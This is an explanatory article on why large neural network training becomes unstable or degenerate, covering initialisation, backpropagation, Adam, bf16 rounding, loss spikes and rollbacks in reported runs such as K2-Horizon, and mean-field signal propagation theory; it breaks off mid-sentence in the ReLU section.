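# Why training large neural networks becomes unstable or degenerate with scale: signal propagation, the neural tangent kernel and feature collapse

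## How a deep network is built, initialised and trained

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, most of which are the entries of matrices. Training starts from random values and changes them in a long series of small steps so that the function's outputs fit a body of data better. Today's language models are networks with billions of parameters, and developers have repeatedly improved them by making them larger. Larger networks are also harder to train. A training procedure that works on a small network can make a wider or deeper one diverge, meaning that the loss, which measures the error of the outputs, rises instead of falling. Other failures are harder to see because the loss still falls smoothly. Some layers may barely change from their random starting values, or the network may come to represent different inputs by nearly the same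 vector. Theories of these failures mostly concern how large sums and products of many terms become as the network grows, and how their sizes change once training has begun.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six language models that the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released with their training logs. The largest, which serves as an example here, has 379 billion parameters.

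### Layers, width and depth

The simplest deep network, the multilayer perceptron, sends a vector through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by a weight matrix and then applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to every entry:

hₗ = φ(Wₗ hₗ₋₁)

Here h₀ is the input and hₗ is the output of layer l. Most networks also add a learned constant, the bias, before applying φ. A common choice of φ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. φ must be nonlinear because a chain of matrices alone is equivalent to a single matrix.

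The vector hₗ has n entries, where n is the layer's width, and the network has L layers, where L is its depth. Each entry is called a unit, and its value is an activation. The layers between input and output are hidden layers, and the activation vectors they compute from an input are that input's features. A hidden weight matrix has n × n entries, so doubling the width quadruples the number of parameters, while doubling the depth doubles it.

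A network's initialisation is the set of random weights it has before training. Each weight is usually drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/n, where n is the layer's input width. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), a paper on tuning large networks, takes this practice as its baseline.

### Random-signed and aligned sums

If n numbers are each +1 or −1, with signs set by independent coin flips, most of them cancel when added. Variances of independent terms add, so the sum has variance n and a typical size of √n. If all the signs agree, the sum has size n. For n = 10,000, the sum's size is about 100 with random signs and 10,000 with matching signs.

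*Tensor Programs V* states more generally that a sum of n similar random terms has typical size Θ(√n) if their mean is zero, and Θ(n) otherwise. A quantity is Θ(n), or "of order n", if for large n it stays between two fixed positive multiples of n.

Even slight alignment can dominate a sum with many terms. Suppose each sign is positive with probability 50.5 per cent. The mean of a term is then only 0.01, but over 10,000 terms this adds up to 100, as much as the random part. Over a million terms, the bias contributes 10,000 and the random part 1,000.

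Each unit in a wide layer sums n products of a weight and an activation. With n = 10,000 and variance 1/n, each initial weight has size about 0.01. If the incoming activations have size about 1, each product also has size about 0.01, and the sum of 10,000 such products with random signs has size about 1. The signal therefore keeps its size through the layer, up to a factor that depends on φ and compounds from layer to layer. A larger variance would make wide layers amplify the signal, and a smaller one would make them shrink it.

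Training breaks the independence between weights and activations. A gradient step on one example changes the weight from unit j to unit i by an amount proportional to δᵢhⱼ, where hⱼ is the incoming activation and δᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the sum at unit i. If the same input is used again, this change adds δᵢ(h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²) to that sum, up to the same constant. This contribution grows like n because all the squares are positive. For a different but related input, enough of the terms still agree in sign that the contribution also grows like n.

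In a layer of width 10,000, an aligned change of 0.0001 in each weight, one per cent of its initial size, moves the unit's sum by 1, which is as much as all the initial weights together produce. The sum grows with √n for random initial weights but with n for the changes made by training, so activations that start at a sensible size can still blow up after a few steps.

### Backpropagation as a product of matrices

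Training needs the gradient, that is, the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter. Backpropagation computes it by the chain rule, starting at the output and working back one layer at a time. Each step back multiplies by the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. For the perceptron above, Jₗ = DₗWₗ, where Dₗ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of φ. In a network of 50 layers the gradient at the input is

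(gradient at the output) × J₅₀ J₄₉ ⋯ J₂ J₁

If every factor scales the gradient's length by 0.9, about 0.5% of it remains after 50 layers. If they scale it by 1.1 instead, it grows about 117-fold. Under plain gradient descent, a vanishing gradient leaves the early layers close to their random initial weights, while an exploding gradient makes their updates far too large.

In *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) derived conditions for vanishing and exploding gradients in networks that read a sequence by applying one matrix repeatedly, so that a long sequence acts like a deep network with shared weights. Let γ be the steepest slope of φ. If the matrix stretches every vector by less than 1/γ, the gradient must vanish exponentially with the number of steps. For tanh, γ is 1. For the logistic sigmoid it is 1/4, so even a matrix that preserves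 lengths shrinks the gradient at least fourfold per step, leaving at most about 10⁻³⁰ of it after 50 steps. A matrix that stretches some vectors by more than 1/γ can make the gradient explode, but the slopes of φ may still prevent this.

Describing each layer's gain with one number is a simplification, since a matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others. *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies* (2017) points out that sharing weights makes the instability worse, because any gain in the shared matrix compounds at every step. When layers have separate random matrices, their gains vary, and the average of the logarithms of those gains determines whether the product grows or shrinks with depth. The product also determines whether a small difference between two inputs grows or fades on its way to the output.

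### The transformer

Most language models are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a learned vector of n numbers. A stack of blocks then modifies these vectors. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. K2-Horizon's largest model has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, vectors of n = 6,144 numbers and 61 blocks.

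In attention, three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query q, a key k and a value v. The score between token i and token j is qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the number of entries in a query or key. A softmax turns a token's scores s₁, s₂, … into positive weights that sum to one, by dividing each exp(sⱼ) by the sum of the exponentials. The output for token i is the weighted average of the values. In a language model that predicts the next token, j runs only over token i and the tokens before it. Several of these computations, called heads, run in parallel, and another matrix combines their outputs. The K2-Horizon model has 48 query heads with d = 128.

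The dot product of q and k is another random-signed sum, which is why it is divided by √d. Vaswani and colleagues noted that if the entries of q and k are independent with mean zero and variance one, their dot product has variance d. For d = 128, the scores would therefore have a typical size of about 11 without the division. A token whose score is 11 higher than another's gets roughly 60,000 times the weight, so the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token and its derivatives would be close to zero. The numbers that enter a softmax are called logits, so attention scores are logits.

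The feed-forward part is a small perceptron in which one matrix widens the vector, a nonlinearity acts on it, and a second matrix brings it back to width n. In a mixture-of-experts model, this part consists of many alternative perceptrons, called experts. A small learned router scores the experts for each token and runs only the best few. K2-Horizon's largest model runs 8 of 192 experts in each layer after the third, plus one shared expert that processes every token, so about 24 billion of its parameters act on each token.

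Each of a block's two parts adds its output to its input, whereas a perceptron layer replaces its input with its output. This addition is called a residual connection, and the running vector that every block adds to is called the residual stream. A normalisation step controls the size of the vectors. Vaswani and colleagues normalised the sum, computing Norm(x + f(x)), where x is the part's input and f is the function it applies. This arrangement is now called post-norm. The alternative, pre-norm, computes x + f(Norm(x)), which normalises the input to f but leaves the stream itself unchanged.

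The original normalisation, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the result by their standard deviation. RMSNorm leaves the mean alone and divides by the root mean square:

RMSNorm(x) = x / √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)/n)

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed the simpler version, RMSNorm, on the hypothesis that subtracting the mean was unnecessary. They found comparable accuracy, with running times 7 to 64 per cent shorter depending on the model. The two operations give the same result on a vector whose mean is already zero (*Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers*, 2023). RMSNorm has since become the usual choice in large language models, though *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) argues that an unconstrained mean can let activations vary more from layer to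 layer. With either operation, the typical entry has size about 1 and the whole vector has length about √n, before the learned scale that most models apply to each entry. A single entry can in principle reach √n, about 78 at width 6,144, if all the others are near zero. *K2-Horizon* identifies this as a possible source of instability in wide models.

After the last block, the output head multiplies each token's vector by one more matrix to produce a logit for every entry in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the token that actually came next. A model that gave all 250,624 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 12.4. Over the last 2,000 steps of its first training phase, K2-Horizon's largest model had an average loss of 0.88, which corresponds to a typical probability of about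 41 per cent for the correct token.

### Gradient descent and Adam

Plain gradient descent updates the weights by W ← W − ηG, where G is the gradient and η is the learning rate. Computing G on all the data would take far too long, so each step uses a fresh batch. The K2-Horizon model, for example, was trained for 450,000 steps with 33.6 million tokens per step.

Large language models rarely use the plain rule. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed keeping two running averages for each parameter, m of its gradient and v of its squared gradient, and updating by

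W ← W − η m/(√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (They also correct both averages for having started at zero.) Multiplying every gradient by the same constant changes m and √v equally, so the step stays the same. A parameter whose gradient is steady moves by about η per step, however large or small that gradient is, and one whose gradient keeps changing sign moves less.

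The bound is only approximate. When a parameter's gradient has long been zero and suddenly becomes nonzero, the parameter moves by (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) times η, where β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the two averages decay. This is 3.2 times η with Kingma and Ba's default values of 0.9 and 0.999, and 0.45 times η with K2-Horizon's 0.9 and 0.95.

Because Adam's step size is fixed, a single step can change a unit's sum more in a wider network. The K2-Horizon model trained at a peak learning rate of 0.00014. At its width of 6,144, the usual initialisation gives weights of about 0.013, so a full Adam step changes a weight by roughly one per cent. If the changes to all 6,144 of a unit's weights matched the signs of its inputs, and each input had size 1, the unit's sum would move by 0.86 in one step, against an initial size of about 1. Real steps fall well short of this, because gradients are noisy and the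 alignment is partial. But the worst case grows in proportion to width, which is a reason to lower the learning rate in wider networks. It is also one reason for warmup, the practice of raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training. The K2 Team raised it from almost zero to its peak over the first 4,500 steps.

Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step. One could get this effect by adding a penalty on squared weights to the loss, but Adam would then divide the penalty's gradient by √v as well, and weights with large gradients would shrink less than others. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, therefore applied the shrinkage separately. Their method, AdamW, is now the common choice, usually in the form that *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) gives:

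W ← W − η(m/(√v + ε) + λW)

K2-Horizon's largest model used a weight decay of λ = 0.073. At the peak learning rate, this shrank each weight by about one part in 98,000 per step, enough to matter over 450,000 steps.

Gradient clipping limits the damage from an unusual batch. In the version of Pascanu and colleagues, when the length of the whole gradient exceeds a threshold, the algorithm shrinks the gradient to the threshold length and keeps its direction. Adam cancels any constant rescaling of the gradients, so clipping helps Adam by keeping one outlier from dominating its running averages. In the K2-Horizon run, with a threshold of 1.0, clipping engaged on about 1.5 per cent of steps in the first phase and 0.5 per cent in the second, and the run still had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss.

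### Sixteen-bit and thirty-two-bit arithmetic

Computers store these numbers with limited precision. The 32-bit format, fp32, keeps 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. The 16-bit format bf16 covers nearly the same range of magnitudes but keeps only 8 binary digits. The next bf16 number after 256 is 258, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding up 10,000 ones, one at a time, with the running total in bf16 therefore gives 256.

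Small updates to large weights are lost in the same way. The K2-Horizon weight decay of one part in 98,000 is far too small for bf16 to register, so rounding would erase it at every step. The K2 Team therefore kept the master copy of the weights in fp32 and used fp32 to add up gradients from different processors. The forward and backward passes ran in bf16, which is faster and takes half the memory but introduces a rounding error of up to 0.4 per cent each time the computation stores a number.

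## Failures reported from large training runs

Developers report two kinds of failure in large training runs. In an unstable run, the loss spikes or diverges, and an automatic monitor usually catches it. In a degenerate run, the loss falls smoothly, but some layers do almost nothing, features stay close to their random starting values, or different tokens end up with nearly the same representation. This wastes computation without interrupting the run, so developers find the problem only if they measure something besides the loss.

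### Measuring unstable and degenerate runs

The loss falls over the course of training and also fluctuates from batch to batch, so a fixed threshold cannot define a spike for a whole run. The Institute of Foundation Models' *K2-V2* (2025), a report on a 70-billion-parameter model, therefore used a relative score, and *K2-Horizon* uses the same one. It compares the loss at each step with m, the median loss over a trailing window of 1 per cent of the run. The typical fluctuation is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance between the losses in the window and their own running medians. The score is

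z = (loss − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

For normally distributed fluctuations, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation. A short spike barely moves the median, so the baseline stays steady during the spike. A step with z above 5 counts as a spike. In *K2-Horizon*, an episode begins at the first such step and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps. In one single-step episode, the 375B model's loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07, which gave a z of about 15, so a rise of roughly 0.06 would have counted as a spike at that point in the run.

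The harm a spike does depends on its duration as well as its height. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling mixture-of-experts models, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can lower benchmark scores towards the level of random guessing.

Diagnosing degenerate runs requires different measurements. To find idle layers, *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) replaces one layer at a time with the linear map that best fits its inputs and outputs, and measures how much performance drops. The model's usefulness score is the share of layers whose replacement significantly hurts performance. This score measures only nonlinear work, since a linear map can replace a layer that does useful linear work. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) instead compares the directions of vectors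 in the residual stream. It also uses the logit lens, which applies the output head to the stream after an intermediate block to show how early the final prediction appears.

To test whether a layer's features changed during training, one can compare its activations on the same inputs before and after. If the relative change is close to zero, the layer still computes almost the same thing as it did with its random initial weights. To test whether token representations have become alike, one can average the cosine similarity between the vectors of different tokens, which approaches 1 as they do. The matrix with one row per token then has only one large singular value.

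A run can also be internally unstable while its loss looks healthy. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that in a mixture-of-experts model, the activations of one or two experts per layer grew rapidly while the median expert stayed normal. Layer 45 blew up while layer 38 remained stable, but the loss curve was indistinguishable from those of runs in which the developers had suppressed the growth. The developers now consider it necessary to monitor the ratio of the largest to the median expert activation norm.

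### The K2-Horizon record

The K2 Team applied its detector to every pre-training run of its six models, including the parts it later discarded. When a run resumes from a checkpoint (a saved copy of its state), any steps it had already taken past that checkpoint become an erased branch. The team calls a resume a rollback if it rewinds more than 250 steps, the usual interval between checkpoints.

| Model | Width | Depth | Peak learning rate | Episodes kept | Episodes erased | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
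|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 1,536 | 28 | 0.0008 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3.7B | 2,560 | 36 | 0.0004 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7B | 4,096 | 36 | 0.0003 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 3.9 |
| 32B | 5,120 | 64 | 0.00015 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 1.2 |
| 36B-A4B | 2,560 | 48 | 0.0004 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 6,144 | 61 | 0.00014 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 13.8 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 6,144 | 61 | 0.00014 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 4.6 |

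In its first phase of 210,000 steps, the 375B model had 83 spike episodes on the accepted trajectory and 184 on erased branches. The team rolled it back 29 times. The deepest rollback rewound 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens. The second phase went better, but it began with a new data mixture and a reset optimiser state, so the improvement has more than one possible cause.

Half of the episodes on the accepted trajectory in phase 1 lasted four steps or fewer, but the median episode peaked at z ≈ 17 and the largest at about 950. In one long excursion that began at step 84,114, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The team restarted training from step 82,001, and the loss stayed normal when the run passed through the same steps again.

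A stretch near step 199,500 was much harder to get past. The loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, well above the 12.4 that a uniform guess over the vocabulary would give. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and spiked again. Across ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked between there and step 199,542. Only a rollback to step 196,000 got the run past this point. New spikes then appeared near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The run resumed more than forty times from step 200,500 before a rollback to step 200,000 let it continue. The detector counts a spike again each time the run replays it, so the 184 erased episodes overstate the number of separate events.

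This pattern suggests that the model was already close to failure at the step 199,500 checkpoint. Starting 3,500 steps earlier gave the weights and Adam's running averages time to develop slightly differently.

The gradient norm is an obvious candidate for an early warning of spikes. The K2 Team modelled the probability that a spike begins at a given step from the preceding gradient norms, controlling for recent spikes and restarts. When the log norm was one standard deviation higher over the preceding ten steps, the odds of a spike were multiplied by 1.9 in phase 1 and by 1.8 in phase 2. The norm 11 to 100 steps earlier did not measurably improve the prediction. The team does not regard even the ten-step signal as an independent warning, because the rise may already be part of the spike.

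### Size and instability in the same table

The table only partly supports the idea that training becomes unstable with scale. The largest model had the highest rate of rollbacks, but the 7B model had the second highest, with 43 rollbacks against 13 for the 32B model. The 7B model's longest rollback rewound 22,124 steps. These two models saw the same batches in the same order, so the data cannot explain the difference. The 32B model is wider and deeper, but it trained at half the learning rate.

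Learning rate alone does not account for the differences between the models either. The 3.7B model used a higher rate than the 7B model and needed only one rollback. The product of learning rate and width, which is the worst-case shift that one Adam step can cause in a unit's sum, is 1.23 for the 7B model, 1.02 for the 3.7B and 0.77 for the 32B. Their accepted episodes follow the same ranking, at 403, 225 and 100. Three models are very little evidence, though, and the other runs break the pattern. The 36B-A4B model, a mixture of experts, has the same width and learning rate as the 3.7B and trained on the same batches, yet it had only 30 episodes. The 375B model has a product of only 0.86.

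The 375B model also differed from the four mid-sized ones in ways unrelated to size. It used larger batches and lacked grouped RMSNorm, which normalises parts of a vector separately and so lowers the maximum magnitude of any single entry. The K2 Team credits grouped RMSNorm with a substantial gain in stability. Its absence may explain some of the 375B model's trouble, but no run in the table separates this effect from that of size.

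### Rollbacks and skipped batches

Developers handled spikes by trial and error well before these models. According to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes during training, Google's researchers saw roughly 20 spikes while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022. Each time, they went back about 100 steps and skipped the batches that had triggered the spike. Meta's researchers lowered the learning rate before restarting training of OPT-175B, also from 2022.

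The PaLM researchers concluded that a loss spike requires a particular batch combined with a particular state of the weights, so bad data alone does not explain why skipping batches works. When they started from a different, earlier checkpoint and trained on the batches that had surrounded a spike, the loss did not spike. The K2-Horizon run fits this explanation, since it eventually got through the steps at which it had repeatedly failed. The Ling developers act on a similar idea when they skip an update that causes a spike and mix its data back into later batches at random.

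If the weights are already vulnerable to loss spikes, removing one trigger leaves the model exposed to the next. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this on small models trained at high learning rates. Skipping the triggering batches and restoring the optimiser's earlier state only delayed the spikes. Masking as little as the 0.2 per cent of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes but slowed learning.

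Rollbacks also require extra computation, so when training K2-V2, the Institute of Foundation Models continued through narrow spikes and rolled back only for wide ones, which it had seen sometimes hurt performance on later tasks.

### Outlier activations in mixture-of-experts models

Several developers have looked for a cause inside the network, and in mixture-of-experts models they have repeatedly found extreme activations in the experts. DeepSeek (2026) reports notable instability in the training of DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. Rollbacks helped only temporarily. The spikes consistently coincided with outliers in the mixture-of-experts layers, and the routing of tokens to experts appeared to make the outliers worse. (DeepSeek also had to constrain its hyper-connections, a widened form of residual connection, because stacks of the plain version often became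 numerically unstable.)

DeepSeek's first remedy, anticipatory routing, stops a change in the weights from immediately changing the routing. At step t the model computes features with its current weights but sends tokens to experts selected using an older copy of the weights. The system fetches the batch for step t in advance, computes the routing then and stores it. This adds about 20 per cent to the running time, so DeepSeek turns it on only after a spike and a short rollback, and later returns to normal training.

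The second remedy limits the activations directly. DeepSeek's experts use SwiGLU, which multiplies two linear projections of the input after passing one of them, the gate, through a smooth nonlinearity. Doubling both projections can roughly quadruple the output, so a moderately large input can produce a huge activation. DeepSeek clamped the linear part to between −10 and 10 and capped the gate at 10, which limits the product's magnitude to about 100. It reports that both remedies left performance intact, but that it lacks a full theoretical understanding of why they work.

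InfiX AI's *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a similar fix applied in the middle of a run, on a model with 209 billion parameters. The spikes coincided with extreme activations in a few experts near the output: the final layer's shared expert and the routed experts of the final three layers. Even in these experts, 99 per cent of activations stayed below 10. InfiX AI clamped both of their projections at 16, which changed only the outliers. The loss rose briefly, then fell below that of the run without clamping. No rollback was needed at any point in pre-training.

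Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a preliminary run in which the loss spiked sharply as the outputs of the experts grew. Clamping SwiGLU lowered benchmark scores. Yandex points out that a clamp has zero derivative beyond its threshold, so the weights that produced a clamped value receive no gradient through it. InfiX AI may have avoided the drop in scores by clamping only a few experts at a high threshold, but DeepSeek clamped throughout the training of both its models, so the disagreement remains unexplained. Yandex settled on applying a z-loss, a penalty on large values, to the outputs of the experts. The spike disappeared, with no observed loss of benchmark performance.

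These diagnoses come from developers who mainly wanted to finish a model, and few of them ran every control. Even so, four separate teams found the problem in the same part of the network.

### Width, depth, learning rate, duration and precision

The cause of spikes in large training runs is unsettled. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists possible causes, including steps that overshoot a steep valley of the loss, crossings of a stability boundary and escapes from the basin of a minimum. Any explanation must fit what developers have seen when they changed the network's size or training method.

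The clearest evidence on width comes from Yandex. The spike in its training run did not appear in smaller models, but it returned when the team removed layers from the full model and kept the original width and number of active experts per token. The spike therefore did not require the full depth, but it did depend on something about the full-width layer. The smaller models may have differed in other ways, so the test does not fully isolate width. Still, a developer who tests only models shrunk in every dimension can miss a failure that a shallow, full-width model would reveal.

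Depth is more closely associated with idle layers. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, a 12-layer model used all of its layers, while a deeper model with 2.56 times the parameters had 18 effective layers and 14 that did little. The Jacobians of deeper layers were also closer to the identity matrix, so those layers passed their input on almost unchanged. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* found unused depth across Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. But stacking many blocks doesn't always produce idle layers. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), models that gained layers during training reached their final performance only at the last layer.

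Learning rate seems to affect when spikes occur as well as how often. K2-V2 lowered its rate along a cosine curve, and the vast majority of its spikes fell in the first 40 per cent of training. In K2-Horizon, the 0.9B model followed a similar schedule and had 91 per cent of its episodes in that period. The runs that held their peak rate had between 43 and 67 per cent of their episodes in that period, compared with the 40 per cent expected from an even spread. The K2 Team suspects that the constant rate is why episodes continued later in training. The later training of the 375B model is consistent with this. It had ten episodes over 24,500 steps at a tenth of the peak rate, and none exceeded z = 5.8. However, the data and sequence length had also changed by then, which weakens this evidence.

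Some failures appear only in long runs. Chen and colleagues trained models of 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, about twelve times the amount usually considered compute-optimal for that size. Two runs with different learning rates had nearly identical losses for most of training. Late in the run, the loss at the higher rate began to rise and never recovered. Such failures happened earlier with smaller batches and later with weight decay. Neither run would have looked abnormal in an analysis of the initial weights or the first few steps.

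Finally, numerical rounding can determine whether the same model trains stably. Chen and colleagues varied the precision of the output head in models of 28 million parameters. The run with the head entirely in bf16 diverged first, one that mixed bf16 and fp32 diverged later, and one with the head in fp32 stayed stable to the end. InfiX AI had noticeably more spikes early in training when it used bf16 to compute rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating its queries and keys. It also found that rounding could make two close routing scores equal and so send a token to a different expert.

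Rounding may also cause failures that are easy to miss. Near the end of K2-V2's training, the learning rate fell below 1 per cent of its peak, and the length of the weight vector almost stopped changing. The Institute of Foundation Models suspects that the updates had become so small that they were lost to rounding. It held the learning rate at 1 per cent of its peak for the rest of pre-training, and the weights began to change again.

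## Signal propagation through random layers

A network can be untrainable before its first training step if its random layers shrink every signal towards zero or map all inputs to nearly the same vector, because the gradients then carry almost no information about how to improve the early layers. Signal propagation refers to how the size and mutual similarity of activations, and the size of gradients, change from layer to layer. Researchers usually calculate it with mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics that treats each layer as infinitely wide. Random fluctuations then average out, and two short equations describe the whole random network.

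### The variance map

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, derived both equations for the perceptron. Let uₗ be the vector of sums that enter the nonlinearity at layer l, called pre-activations:

uₗ = Wₗ φ(uₗ₋₁) + bₗ

The weights and biases are random with mean zero. Each weight has variance σ_w²/n, and each bias has variance σ_b². The usual initialisation, with weight variance 1/n, corresponds to σ_w² = 1.

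For a given output of the previous layer, the variances of the random terms add, so each entry of uₗ has variance σ_w² times the mean square of the incoming activations, plus σ_b². In a wide layer the previous pre-activations follow a normal distribution with some variance qₗ₋₁, and the mean square over n units is close to its expected value. With z for a standard normal variable and E for the average over it, this gives the variance map:

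qₗ = σ_w² E[φ(√qₗ₋₁ z)²] + σ_b²

For φ = tanh, applying the map repeatedly brings q to a fixed value q* that doesn't depend on the input. Poole and colleagues found that this often takes only about four layers, and that simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer matched the theory closely. A deep tanh network therefore loses almost all information about the length of its input within a few layers.

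### The correlation map and χ

Losing the length does little harm if the direction survives. Suppose two inputs, a and b, pass through the same random network. Their pre-activations at any one unit use the same weights, so they are jointly normal with some correlation c. Once both have variance q*, the correlation follows a map of its own:

cₗ = (σ_w² E[φ(u_a) φ(u_b)] + σ_b²) / q*

Here u_a = √q* z₁ and u_b = √q* (cₗ₋₁ z₁ + √(1 − cₗ₋₁²) z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables. If cₗ₋₁ = 1, then u_a = u_b, the numerator equals q*, and cₗ = 1, so identical inputs stay identical. Inputs that are close but not identical may converge or separate.

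If two pre-activations differ by a small amount δ, the activations differ by about φ′(u)δ. The same variance calculation as before shows that the next layer multiplies the mean squared difference by

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²]

This number is also the slope of the correlation map at c = 1.

Gradients follow the same rule backward. The gradient at a unit is φ′(u) times a weighted sum of the gradients in the layer above. The weighted sum contributes a factor σ_w² to the mean square and the slope contributes E[φ′²], so each step back multiplies the mean squared gradient by χ. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) derived this by assuming that the backward pass uses random weights independent of those in the forward pass. Real backpropagation reuses the same matrices, but the assumption is harmless here. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*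 (Caesar, 2026) shows that for a gradient with a random direction at the output, the squared length has exactly the same distribution over random networks as the squared distance between two nearby inputs, at any width.

### Order, chaos and the critical line

When χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase. Each layer shrinks the differences between signals, so any two inputs converge to the same representation. Gradients vanish during backpropagation for the same reason. A small change to an early weight slightly changes the signal at that layer, and later layers shrink that change until it barely affects the output.

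When χ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase. Even two nearly identical inputs separate until their correlation falls to a fixed value c*, and gradients explode. This phase interested Poole and colleagues because random networks in it can compute very complicated functions. In their simulations, a circle of inputs became a tangled curve, and they calculated that its total curvature grows exponentially with depth. But a network is very hard to train by gradient descent when every small change to its early weights drastically alters its output.

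The boundary χ = 1 in the plane of σ_w² and σ_b² is called the critical line or the edge of chaos. Larger weights push inputs apart, while biases pull them together because every input receives the same bias. For tanh, the line starts at σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0, where the settled signal is so small that the network is effectively linear. It also passes through σ_w² = 1.95 and σ_b² = 0.09.

Criticality controls only first-order changes. *Critical initialization destabilizes higher input derivatives in wide scalar-input networks* (2026) finds that higher derivatives of the output with respect to the input are unstable under critical initialization.

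### The maximum trainable depth

Away from the critical line, correlations approach their final value exponentially, in proportion to exp(−l/ξ), where ξ is a depth scale measured in layers. In the ordered phase ξ = −1/ln χ, which is about 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and about 99.5 for χ = 0.99. It becomes infinite at χ = 1. (In the chaotic phase a similar formula applies, with the slope of the correlation map taken at c*.)

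Schoenholz and colleagues measured gradients in random networks with 240 layers of 300 units. On images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the gradient grew or shrank exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at roughly the predicted rate. They then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers, with σ_w² between 1 and 4 and σ_b² fixed at 0.05. The networks were trainable up to a depth of about 6ξ, which is about 57 layers at χ = 0.9 and about 600 at χ = 0.99. The same limit held for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, with short and long training and with two optimisers.

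The factor of 6 is empirical. It means that a network can still train when the difference between inputs shrinks by a factor of up to e⁶, or about 400, but Schoenholz and colleagues had no explanation for that threshold.

Their experiments with dropout help separate the two possible causes of failure. Dropout randomly sets some activations to zero during training. Two copies of the same input then receive different masks and no longer stay identical, so ξ remains finite even where gradients keep their size. With only 1 per cent of activations dropped, networks deeper than about 100 layers failed to train, and ξ predicted this depth limit well. Stable gradients were therefore not enough for training, because the network also had to preserve the relation between its inputs.

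### ReLU and He initialisation

ReLU falls outside that analysis because its variance map usually has no fixed point, but its maps are simple to calculate. It sets half of all normally distributed pre-activations to zero, so E[φ(√q z)²] = q/2, and its squared slope averages 1/2. Without biases, each layer therefore multiplies the variance by σ_w²/2, and χ is also σ_w²/2. Starting from pre-activations of size 1, fifty layers give:

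| σ_w² | Factor per layer | Mean square after 50 layers | Typical size after 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.2 | 1.1 | 117 | 11 |

Squared gradients change by the same factors as they propagate backward. With σ_w² = 2.2, the growth is still mild at 50 layers, but 500 layers would multiply the typical size by about 2 × 10¹⁰.

The middle row is He initialisation, which draws weights with variance 2/n. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) derived this value in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* by requiring that ReLU layers preserve variance. The earlier "Xavier" rule assumed a linear network and used 1/n, so in a ReLU network it shrinks the signal by a factor of √2 per layer.

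This shrinkage is about 2,000-fold over 22 layers. A 22-layer image classifier still trained with either rule, though its error began to fall earlier with the new one. Over 30 layers the shrinkage is about 33,000-fold, and a 30-layer network trained only with the new rule. With the old rule, its gradients were all close to zero and training stalled. On a 14-layer network that trained with either rule, the new one made no noticeable difference to accuracy, with error rates of 33.8 and 33.9 per cent.

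*Dropout Universality* (2026) points out that He initialisation coincides with the critical point in mean-field theory. For ReLU, the critical line consists only of this point, σ_w² = 2 with zero bias.

### Convergence of inputs at the critical point

At the critical point, signals keep their size and nearby inputs neither converge nor separate exponentially. *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (2019) proves that inputs still converge there, with correlations tending to 1, but more slowly.

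For ReLU one can follow this exactly. If θ is the angle between two activation vectors, the next angle θ′ in a very wide network satisfies

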